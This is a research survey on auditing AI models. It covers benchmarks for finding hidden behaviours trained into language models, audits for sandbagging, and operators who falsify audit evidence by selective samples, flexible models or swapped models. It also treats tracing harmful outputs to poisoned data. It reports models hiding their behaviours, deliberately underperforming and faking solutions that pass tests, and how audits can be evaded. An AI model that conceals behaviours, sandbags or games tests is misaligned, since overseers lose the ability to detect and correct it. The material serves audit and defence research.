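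*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger report that the teams had different levels of access. They add that *sparse autoencoders*, which split a model's activations into features that people can often name, could recover the objective, but asking the model directly never did under realistic conditions.

This shows that people can find a concealed objective, and it is some evidence that white-box tools help. But four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck, and the same people cannot repeat the game with different tools once they know the answer.

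### AuditBench and its automated auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues made audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of one language model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering the user, while others appear only in certain discussions, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests on foreign policy questions.

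Each behaviour appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to reveal it. They taught it through either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model with that behaviour. They then trained the models to give unrevealing answers to questions that had previously exposed the behaviour. One version used only the unrevealing answers, while the stricter version also penalised the revealing ones.

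The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model checks whether any guess is right. Each combination of model and tool is run 16 times, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

In an ordinary chat, hidden markers show the model whose turn it is, and the model writes the assistant's turn. Three of the tools change this arrangement. *Prefilling* supplies the first words of the answer, *user sampling* has the model write the user's next message, and *text completion* has it continue plain text with no chat format. A model may reveal things in these settings that it has learned not to reveal as an assistant. Each tool had a simple version and a batch version, in which another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and ran them at once.

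| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Needs weights or activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Simple versions of the three sampling tools | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Batch prefilling | No | 51.6% |
| Batch user sampling | No | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | No | 58.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

None of the white-box tools matched the batch tools. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, put the best of them at 44%.

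These results contradict Casper and colleagues less than they seem to. Even batch text completion failed in 42% of runs, and the scoring was generous, since a run with nine wrong guesses and one right one counted as a success. Because all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the benchmark also cannot measure a false positive rate. A real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to find out which, if any, were true.

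### Why evidence did not always help the agent

The simple and batch tools use the same kinds of sampling, so the rise from about 35% to more than 50% came mainly from having someone other than the agent write the prompts. When the agent wrote its own prompts, it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

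Other tools produced misleading evidence. Steering towards honesty adds to a model's activations a direction that researchers associate with honest answers. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent time investigating these false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated tool that runs test conversations and scores them. The overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%, because agents that read the summaries investigated much less themselves. These agents detected a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but detected excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60.

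Even accurate evidence can be hard to interpret, because working out a behaviour from evidence is much harder than recognising evidence for a behaviour one already has in mind. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

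White-box tools helped a lot in some cases. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation when asked about specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with *activation oracles*, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. It found it in 15 runs with batch text completion, which needs no white-box access. No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Batch user sampling exposed this behaviour in nearly every run, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

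AuditBench therefore measures how well one agent used particular tools, not how much information the weights contain. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found more benefit from white-box access in models trained to keep a secret. Its white-box tools beat ordinary questioning in most settings, though prefilling was also highly effective.

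### How the training method changed the results

Batch text completion led almost entirely because of its results on the models trained on documents. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on those with milder training against disclosure and 82.6% on those with stricter training. The overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% for the models trained on conversations. A model that has learned from documents about itself tends to write similar documents when given plain text to continue, much as the poisoned models that Microsoft scanned repeated parts of their poisoned training data.

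On the hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and then with the stricter method, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of 12 did worse. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stricter training.

The ranking of the tools therefore depends on which models the benchmark contains. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which training method best represents future commercial models. They add that narrow fine-tuning may make hidden behaviours easier to find, as Minder and colleagues' results suggest. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training might leave fewer clues for either kind of tool.

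### Sampling that a chat service may not offer

The three most successful tools in AuditBench are black-box in the sense that they need no weights or activations. But they require control over the format of the text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't provide. A user can type a message but normally can't remove the markers around it or have the model write the next user message.

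Services for programmers don't always let users write the beginning of a model's answer either. Anthropic's developer documentation states that some models return an error if a request includes one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), version 1.0 of the company's Python library, released in August, removed its long-deprecated text-completion interface. Companies may have good reasons for such restrictions, since the methods that help auditors can also help people get around a model's safety training.

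For an auditor with only a chat window, the relevant figure from AuditBench is closer to 35.5% than to 58.0%. An operator could let selected auditors sample raw text without giving them the weights. When an audit report describes the auditors' access only as "black-box", readers can't tell whether they had just a chat window or could also sample raw text.

### Training a model to describe its own behaviour

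One newer method uses access to a model's weights to get plain-language answers about its behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues built hundreds of versions of one model, each with a known behaviour. They then trained a single small set of additional weights, an *introspection adapter*, that makes any of these versions describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to an unfamiliar version of the same model and ask that version to describe its behaviour.

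With this adapter, the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but the current version of AuditBench reports 58.0% for batch text completion, so it is unclear whether the adapter is better. White-box access is at least no longer far behind black-box access. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

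The researchers also tested the adapter on a replica of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had 52 known tendencies to exploit the reward model. The adapter revealed 16 of them, compared with 2 when the researchers questioned the model without it. Its output never stated the underlying objective, so an auditor would have had to infer the objective from those tendencies.

These adapters may do worse on models unlike those they were trained on. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an adapter quickly memorised its training models and then stopped improving on AuditBench. They made more training examples by averaging the weights of pairs of models, which raised the rate of correct descriptions by 4.7 percentage points. Averaging also helped when the suspect model had been fine-tuned with different settings, which is useful because auditors often don't know how a suspect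 model was trained.

### Matching the access to the behaviour

Auditors can detect behaviour that appears in most conversations through ordinary chat, and access to the weights would add little. The AuditBench agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion without other tools, even though the models rarely admitted to them.

Behaviour that depends on a rare condition is much harder to find. Let $q$ be the share of an auditor's queries that meet the condition, and $r$ the chance that the model then shows the behaviour. The chance that $n$ queries all miss it is $(1-qr)^n$, so by the same reasoning as before, the auditor needs about

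$$n\approx\frac{3}{qr}$$

queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If one query in 10,000 meets the condition and the model then shows the behaviour half the time, the auditor needs about 60,000 queries. An auditor who knows the condition and can reproduce it needs only five.

Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits rarely exposed a narrowly conditioned behaviour unless the auditor knew whom it favoured, and that most attempts failed even then. Each result of zero detections came from 30 answers, and even if those were independent, the true detection rate could be nearly 10%. They were not fully independent, because the researchers used ten prompts three times each. If the three answers to a prompt always agreed, there would effectively be only ten trials, and the true rate could be as high as about 26%.

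An auditor could test every plausible combination of beneficiary and condition, which Lamerton and Roger consider possible in principle but too expensive for a broad search. Testing 100 of each, 20 times per combination, would take 200,000 conversations. The number of combinations grows too quickly for brute force, as it does in the search for triggers. Outside-the-box information is more useful because it can help the auditor choose which conditions to test. Training data may contain the condition itself, as Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations did. White-box tools can sometimes provide a similar clue, as the sparse autoencoder did for AI regulation.

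Auditors need permission to train a model in order to find its hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners could tell which of five models were *sandbagging*, or scoring below their real ability on a test. After 160 person-hours with queries and linear probes, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model but also reacted to harmless quirks in others.

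The auditors then got permission to fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some of the harmless ones, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. But auditors who only need to know whether a model has a dangerous ability can use the score after training, even if they can't explain why the earlier score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now, but warn that models which underperform for other reasons may be harder to restore than the ones they built.

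## Auditing an operator that can falsify the evidence

An auditor who sends queries usually assumes that the answers come from the model that customers use, but an operator who expects to fail the audit has a reason to make that assumption false. *Fade to grey* (Le Merrer and Tredan, 2026) argues that auditing research has largely overlooked this conflict of interest, in which the auditor wants an accurate assessment and the operator wants the most profitable model. The paper compares the problem with the diesel emissions scandal, in which a company built cars that lowered their emissions when they detected a test, so even accurate test measurements did not show what the cars emitted on the road.

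They also argue that every assumption an auditor relies on gives the operator another thing to manipulate. For example, the auditor may have to assume that a data sample is representative or that a description of the model is true. This is compatible with the argument that extra access can't hurt an auditor who uses it well, because the danger comes from relying on a disclosure that the auditor can't verify, and the auditor can ignore it.

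Evidence can also be wrong without any fraud, and an outsider may be unable to tell a mistake from a deception. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm changed without notice. In other cases, companies shared data with errors that undermined published research.

### A fair-looking sample from an unfair lender

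A bank that wants to prove its fairness can publish some of its past decisions. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, asked whether outsiders could tell if the bank had chosen them selectively. They measured fairness by *demographic parity*, which compares approval rates in two groups:

$$\text{gap}=\big|\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{group A})-\Pr(\text{approved}\mid\text{group B})\big|$$

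In their example, incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The bank approves members of group A with incomes above 0.3 and members of group B with incomes above 0.5, so it approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B, a true gap of 0.2. From 1,000 applications, the researchers selected 200 in which the two groups' approval rates were nearly equal and the incomes stayed as close as possible to the real ones.

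The detector had the incomes and groups of 200 other applicants, but not the bank's decisions on them. It compared their incomes with the published ones, using a test with a false positive rate of 5%. When the published approval rate was about 60% in both groups, the published gap was below 0.1 and the test rejected the selected samples about 5% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The small sample partly explains this. To show a 60% approval rate in group A, the bank has to publish 60 people with incomes above 0.3 for every 100 members, instead of the true 70. That is a difference of 10 percentage points, and with about 100 members of the group in each dataset, the test flags only differences of at least about 19. With about 370 in each, it would flag a difference of 10, so larger datasets would start to expose this bank. They would help less if the bank's decisions also depended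 on something missing from the comparison data, because the bank might then hardly need to alter the incomes.

Fukuchi and colleagues repeated the experiment with real records of criminal defendants in Florida and their scores from COMPAS, a program that rates the risk of reoffending. They selected 2,000 of 4,000 records, which significantly reduced the gap between black and white defendants. The selected records were still as close to a separate set of records as a random sample was.

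A fairness test on data the operator selected is therefore weak evidence. The auditor can avoid this problem by choosing the cases and querying the model directly, but the operator may still change the model afterwards.

### Questions that limit later changes

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how to choose questions so that the audit result still holds if the operator later changes its model. In the paper's setting, the operator declares what kind of model it uses, such as a linear classifier. It may later switch to any other model of that kind that gives the same answers to the audited questions. If the answers differed, the auditor could detect the change by asking the questions again.

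Suppose there are 1,000 possible incomes, and a bank declares that it approves everyone above some income threshold and rejects everyone else. The auditor asks about the middle income, then about the middle of the half that still contains the threshold, and so on. Ten answers are enough to locate the threshold, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. The bank can't then move the threshold without contradicting one of its answers. If the bank may use a different threshold for each of two groups, the auditor needs 20 questions.

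Random questions give a good estimate of the current gap but may do much less to restrict later changes. In an example from Yan and Zhang, the auditor has asked about a random half of a group's members. If the declared kind of model can produce any combination of answers for this group, the bank can still change its decisions on the other half and shift the gap by up to 0.5.

Their best method chooses each question to minimise the number of further questions needed in the worst case. Finding that question is computationally intractable, so they also give a practical version that needs somewhat more questions. Both versions require the operator's declaration to be true and the declared kind of model to be restrictive enough.

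### A flexible model that agrees with every audited answer

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, examined what happens when the model can fit any set of answers. Take a bank with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. The auditor asks about 100 from each group, and the model approves 50 of each, so the measured gap is zero. The bank then switches to a model that repeats all 200 answers and decides the other cases by group:

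| Applicants approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Not audited | 900 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Total | 950 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |

Group A's approval rate is now 0.9 higher than group B's. If the bank favoured group B instead, it would be 0.9 lower. The difference between the two rates can therefore lie anywhere in a range of 1.8, out of a possible 2. Godinot and colleagues prove that for a fully flexible model this range is always

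$$2-\Big(\Pr(\text{audited}\mid\text{group A})+\Pr(\text{audited}\mid\text{group B})\Big)$$

The formula depends only on the share of each group that the auditor asked about, so choosing questions carefully is no better than choosing them at random. To reduce the range to 0.1, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of each group.

Partly flexible models are also hard to audit. Godinot and colleagues considered a model that can memorise approvals for up to 500 of 1,000 people and rejects everyone else. Even the best choice of 300 questions left a range of about 1.

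They then tested linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision tree on three datasets, covering students, defendants and incomes. More flexible models generally left a wider range. On two of the datasets, the most accurate settings were easy to audit, so an honest operator would probably choose an auditable model anyway. But in most cases an operator could switch to the settings hardest to audit and lose less than 1% in accuracy. That loss comes only from using a more flexible model. A bank that used the flexibility to reject every member of one group would presumably lose much more.

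The experiments covered only yes-or-no decisions on tabular data. Le Merrer and Tredan expect the problem to be serious for the large models behind the current AI boom, which are flexible enough for an operator to fit them to a limited set of audited answers and still pursue other aims on other inputs.

The bank's switch works only because the bank knows which applicants the auditor asked about. If it had already been approving 95% of group A, about 95 of 100 randomly chosen members would have been approved, not 50. A second audit with new random questions would expose the switch, unless the bank recognised the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) assumes that the operator can recognise the audit and sees all the questions before answering. To judge whether the operator has manipulated the answers, the auditor then needs some prior knowledge of which answers are likely.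 *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* instead uses cryptography to hide the auditor's queries from the operator.

### Explanations that fit one decision

Auditors can also ask for explanations of a model's decisions. Godinot and colleagues note that truthful explanations could make audits much more efficient. For a linear classifier, a single answer and the change to the input that would have reversed it can reveal the whole model.

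A false explanation can look as convincing as a true one. Suppose a bank rejects an applicant because of her postcode but tells her that applicants need an income of 30,000. She earns 28,000, so the explanation is consistent with the decision and she cannot refute it. An auditor could refute it by finding somebody who earned less than 30,000 and got a loan. But if the bank adds conditions to the explanation, such as the age of the account and the size of the loan, fewer applicants match her case and a contradiction becomes harder to find.

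Fukuchi and colleagues cite 2019 work showing that operators can generate fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions. Le Merrer and Tredan add that checking explanations by querying the model takes too many queries to be practical. An auditor can use a stated reason to choose what to test next, but not as evidence of how the model decided.

### Testing whether a service runs the audited model

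Even a thorough audit is of little use to customers if the service runs a different model from the one audited. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints (access points for particular models) at shadow APIs, services that offer well-known models outside the developers' official channels. It compared their answers to a fixed set of questions with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. Some requests for GPT-5 produced answers that resembled those of cheaper models.

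One answer rarely reveals a substitution, because a language model can answer the same question in many ways. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare two samples of answers to the same prompts, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the service. Let $y$ and $y'$ be answers from the trusted copy, $z$ and $z'$ answers from the service, and $k$ the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The test estimates

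$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

If both samples come from the same model, two answers from the same sample match about as often as two answers from different samples, so $D$ differs from zero only by chance. To find out how large $D$ could get by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the samples and recalculates it.

Suppose the real model answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time, a cheaper one answers "yes" 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Two answers from the real model match 82% of the time, two from the cheaper model 52%, and one from each 58%. So $D=0.82+0.52-2\times0.58=0.18$.

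Gao and colleagues ran the test on ten answers to each of 25 prompts. With a false positive rate of 5%, it typically detected 77.4% of cases in which somebody had compressed the model, by storing its weights less precisely, or added a hidden watermark to its output. It detected the mildest compression much less often. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected swaps between unrelated models but detected some swaps within the Llama family only about 75% of the time.

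Three researchers tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. The outputs of eleven endpoints differed from those of the weights that Meta had published. Compression, different settings or a programming mistake could explain the difference, so it doesn't prove fraud. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

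### Substituting only some of the answers

The test is much less sensitive if the operator sends only some requests to a cheaper model. If the cheaper model in the example answers 20% of all requests, the service returns "yes" 84% of the time and $D$ falls from 0.18 to 0.0072. $D$ is proportional to the square of the share of requests sent to the cheaper model, so a 20% share leaves 4% of the original distance.

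*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure. When a compressed model gave 20% of the answers, the test did no better than chance. For smaller models, its recall stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the compressed version. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style also failed to distinguish compressed models from the originals, with accuracies of 49% to 52%.

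Asking a model for its name doesn't help much, since the operator can instruct it to give a different one. The probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens are stronger evidence, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the operator can refuse to return the probabilities. Four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned none.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model locally and calculates how surprising each token is. Let $s_t$ be the surprise at token $t$, $H_t$ the surprise the model would expect there, and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. The score of an answer is

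$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

Answers from the claimed model usually score close to zero, and few exceed 3. Honest services also use different settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. These differences tend to shift the whole batch of answers, so the method first estimates one temperature for the batch. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if there are too many. The limit was between 5 and 8 out of 200 in the main tests. If the operator substitutes 10% of the answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the other model. This number is proportional to the substituted share, not to its square.

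An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees. The following table gives the share of such audits that flagged a service claiming to run Qwen3.8-27B, with normal settings and answers of up to 400 tokens:

| Substitute model | 5% substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
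| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same earlier release, served by different companies. Mei and colleagues don't explain why the developer's version almost always escaped detection. In 13 of the 16 combinations of models and settings, the method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time.

On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. But another endpoint, which openly added its own system prompt, triggered an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Auditors should therefore ask the operator about an alarm before making an accusation.

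Mei and colleagues also tried a rank test and an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test. The rank test compares one answer from the service with about 100 from a local copy of the model, and the ranks should be evenly spread if the models are the same (*DiFR*, 2025). After Mei and colleagues adjusted both tests to tolerate honest differences in settings, neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. Their employer developed the method that performed best, so an independent comparison would be useful.

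### When the operator owns the only reference

All of these tests need a trustworthy reference to compare the service with. Mei and colleagues' method requires the weights. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs no weights and at most a few hundred output tokens, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also works from visible text alone, but both require a trusted service that runs the same model. There may be no such service if the suspect is the developer of a closed model.

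Gao and colleagues suggest using a service's own earlier answers as the reference. An auditor could collect a sample during the audit and later compare it with answers obtained through ordinary customer accounts. This would also help detect an operator who showed the auditor a special version of the model. The questions should be new, because an operator can recognise published test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

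Even a perfect match covers only the kinds of prompt in the sample, so it can't rule out a backdoor in the version that customers use.

### Evidence that is harder to falsify

Hardware can provide more direct evidence. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a processor that can certify which code and weights it is running. If the auditor publishes a short digital fingerprint of the audited weights, customers can check that the service still uses them. Cai and colleagues found that this protection slowed a Llama model with 8 billion weights by about 15% when the machine handled one request at a time, and by 3% when it handled 64 at once. Customers then have to trust the chip manufacturer, and the operator has to agree to use the system.

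Mathematical proofs that a model produced a given answer would require less trust in hardware but are far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier.

Certifying the weights does not show how the operator arrived at them. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor can't detect hand-edited parameters from queries alone, but can with both the training data and the code. An operator can also train many models and present only the one that looks best in an audit. Repeating the training with the same code and data would not expose this, because the operator didn't alter the chosen model. The paper suggests combining code and data audits with pre-registration, in which the developer commits to a plan in advance.

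The same analysis assumes that operators are reluctant to fabricate documents because the penalties could be severe. But describing a manipulation vaguely, as "post-processing" or "model search", may be less risky. Penalties for outright lies are therefore not enough if the rules allow descriptions too vague to check.

Le Merrer and Tredan conclude that auditors should rely on as few assumptions about the model as possible, and that the law should let them verify whatever the operator discloses, for example by examining data on its servers. Godinot and colleagues also want regulators to have more than black-box access, or to require operators to supply proofs that are easy to check. "Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers" reports that European laws, including the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, increasingly require outside assessments, and that companies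 have delayed or withheld data they had promised or were required to provide.

The kind of access an inspector has matters as much as the right to it. An inspector who receives a copy of the weights can study it but still doesn't know whether customers are using the same model. To find out, the inspector would have to examine the live servers, obtain a hardware certificate, or compare the copy's answers with those ordinary customers receive.

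## Tracing a harmful output to its cause

A programmer asks a company's coding assistant for a function that displays visitors' comments on a web page. The assistant writes code that inserts each comment as typed. Anyone could post a comment containing a program that would run in the browser of everyone who opened the page. The programmer notices the flaw and sends the company the request and the answer.

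The company has one harmful answer, which could have several causes. Language models pick each token at random according to its probability, so the answer may have been due to chance. An attacker may have manipulated the input, poisoned the training data or altered the finished weights. Somebody may have changed the system prompt, or the service may have sent the request to a different model.

### Tests that separate the causes

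| Possible cause | Test | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the identical request and count the unsafe answers | Queries with the same context and settings |
| Manipulated input | Remove parts of the context, then try the full context on an unrelated model | Everything the model received, including text the service added |
| Poisoned training data | Find the suspected examples and train again without them | Weights, training data and training code |
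| Altered weights | Compare the running weights with the approved release | Live servers and release records |
| Changed system prompt | Repeat the request with the approved prompt | Prompt history and logs |
| Substituted model | Compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy | Queries and a trusted copy |

The company starts with the simplest test and repeats the request 1,000 times. If 20 answers are unsafe, chance is enough to explain the one the programmer received. The company might still ask why the rate is 2%, but a model can learn this flaw without any attacker because plenty of public code has it. If 950 answers are unsafe, something is making the unsafe code likely.

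A company that has kept records can check the prompt and the weights in minutes. It can compare weights by their *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one weight changes. If the running weights and the system prompt both match the approved release, neither was changed after approval and the model wasn't substituted, but the approved release may itself contain a backdoor. A company that rents its model from another provider can't inspect the running weights, so it has to use the statistical tests for model substitution.

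Next the company examines the input, which includes the request and several of the programmer's files. It removes one file at a time and repeats the request. *TracLLM* (2025) describes a tool that helps with this kind of search by looking for the texts in a long context that led a model to a wrong answer. Suppose removing one file cuts the rate of unsafe answers from 95% to 2%.

This result could mean that the file contains either hidden instructions, which would be a prompt injection, or the trigger for a backdoor. To help tell which, the company can try the same context on an unrelated model. If that model also writes unsafe code, the input alone is probably responsible. If it writes safe code, a backdoor becomes more likely, but not certain, because prompt injections don't always transfer between models.

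Here the file contains nothing more unusual than an ordinary comment, and the unrelated model writes safe code. The company's model from before the latest round of fine-tuning produces unsafe code only 2% of the time, even when given the file. The fine-tuning data are now the most likely cause.

### What the programmer could find out alone

With black-box access, the programmer could also repeat the request, remove files and try another company's assistant. These tests might show that one file makes one service likely to write the unsafe code. They couldn't show whether the cause was poisoned data, altered weights or a changed system prompt, because all three can produce the same answers.

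Timing can help a little. If the behaviour began suddenly and the company hadn't announced a new model, the cause is more likely to be a changed prompt or a substituted model than poisoned training data. But the programmer would need answers to the same request from before the change, and companies update models unannounced often enough to confuse the comparison. If the company changes the service again the next day, the programmer may be unable to reproduce the answer.

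### The influence of one training example

*Training data attribution* estimates which training examples contributed to an output. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) presents this as a counterfactual question about how the model's prediction would change if a particular example were altered or removed. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example. Testing each of 80,000 fine-tuning examples this way would mean training 80,000 more models.

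*Influence functions*, a method from classical statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on a training example $z$, and let $a$ be the harmful answer together with its request. The method gives $z$ a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ of extra weight in training:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\Big]$$

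It then calculates how quickly the loss on the harmful answer changes as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero:

$$\text{influence}(z,a)=-\,\nabla_\theta L(a,\hat\theta)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

From right to left, the training gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ gives the strength and direction of the example's push on the weights. $H$ is the *Hessian*, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction. Its inverse converts the push into a movement of the weights. They barely move in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving would raise the loss on the other examples, but they move a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The test gradient $\nabla_\theta L(a,\hat\theta)$ then converts the movement into a change in the loss on the harmful answer. A negative influence means that the example made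 the answer more likely.

Take a model with only two weights, a training gradient of $(2,2)$ and a test gradient of $(5,1)$. If the curvature is 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the influence is

$$-\Big(5\times\frac{2}{100}+1\times\frac{2}{1}\Big)=-2.1$$

Without the Hessian it would be $-12$, and most of that would come from a weight that hardly changes. Removing an example corresponds to setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$, so with 80,000 examples, removing this one would raise the loss on the harmful answer by only about 0.00003.

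The Hessian matters even more for a planted rule. In the earlier linear classifier, only 100 of the million examples contain the trigger, and only those add curvature in the direction of the trigger's weight. The loss is therefore about 10,000 times flatter in that direction than if every example contained the trigger, and the inverse Hessian magnifies the influence of the 100 examples by the same factor. Removing one of them then has about a hundredth of the effect of removing them all, rather than a millionth.

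### Approximations for large models

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with $6.4\times10^{19}$ entries, which would fill about 256 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. Researchers therefore approximate it. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), an approximation called EK-FAC has made it possible to trace language models' behaviour with influence functions. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it mainly stores two matrices with about 34 million entries in total, compared with 280 trillion in the exact version.

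Practitioners also add a small constant to every curvature so that the inverse doesn't become enormous in nearly flat directions. This can hide a backdoor. On a scale where the typical curvature is 1, the curvature in the direction of the trigger's weight is 0.0001. Adding 0.01 raises it to 0.0101, which reduces the estimated influence of the poisoned examples about a hundredfold.

The formula also describes infinitesimal changes, but an investigator wants to know the effect of removing whole examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the actual effects of reweighting or filtering the data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites work that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks.

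*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) proposes avoiding the Hessian by training one copy of the model slightly towards the answer under investigation and another slightly away from it. The investigator then measures the loss on each training example under both copies and ranks the examples by the difference. This still requires running both copies on every candidate example, and the ranking only estimates influence.

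### Poison Forensics: searching for groups

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) presented the first system for tracing an attack back to poisoned training data. They had tried influence functions on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a simple backdoor, but recall and *precision* (the share of flagged examples that are poisoned) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

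They attributed the poor results to poisoning being a group effect, in which no single example matters much. Their system therefore looks for groups. It requires the weights, the training data, the training process and the exact input that caused the mistake, and it works as follows:

1. For every training example, calculate how the weights of the last layer would change if the model forgot it.
2. Split the examples into two clusters according to these changes.
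3. Make the model approximately forget one cluster, by training it to give every class equal probability on those examples while still performing well on the rest.
4. Repeat the attack. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the forgotten cluster is innocent, and the search continues among the remaining examples.

With $F$ for the original model, $F^-$ for the model after forgetting, $x_a$ for the attacker's input and $y_a$ for the wrong label, a cluster is innocent if

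$$L\big(F^-(x_a),y_a\big)\le L\big(F(x_a),y_a\big)$$

For the CIFAR-10 backdoor, the average loss on the wrong answer was 0.09 before forgetting. It fell to 0.02 after the model forgot a clean cluster and rose to 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one. These losses correspond to wrong-answer probabilities of roughly 91%, 98% and 0.1%, so the two kinds of cluster were easy to tell apart.

Shan and colleagues tested their system on nine combinations of attack and dataset, eight with image classifiers and one with a malware classifier, and ran 1,000 attacks in each. Its precision ranged from 98.4% to 99.8% and its recall from 96.8% to 99.9%, and a trace took between 2 minutes and three and a half hours. Spectral signatures had a precision of 43.2% and a recall of 67.4% on a backdoor that people activated by wearing glasses. The poisoned photographs that Shan and colleagues' system missed in that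 test had little effect on the attack. Leaving them out of the training data lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equal number of random poisoned photographs.

The same procedure can distinguish poisoning from other causes. An ordinary mistake or an adversarial example depends on the details of the whole trained model, so making the model forget either cluster should affect it. If the first round can't rule out either cluster as a cause, the system reports that the data was not poisoned. Shan and colleagues tested this on 2,000 adversarial examples and a smaller number of ordinary mistakes, and the system attributed none of them to poisoning.

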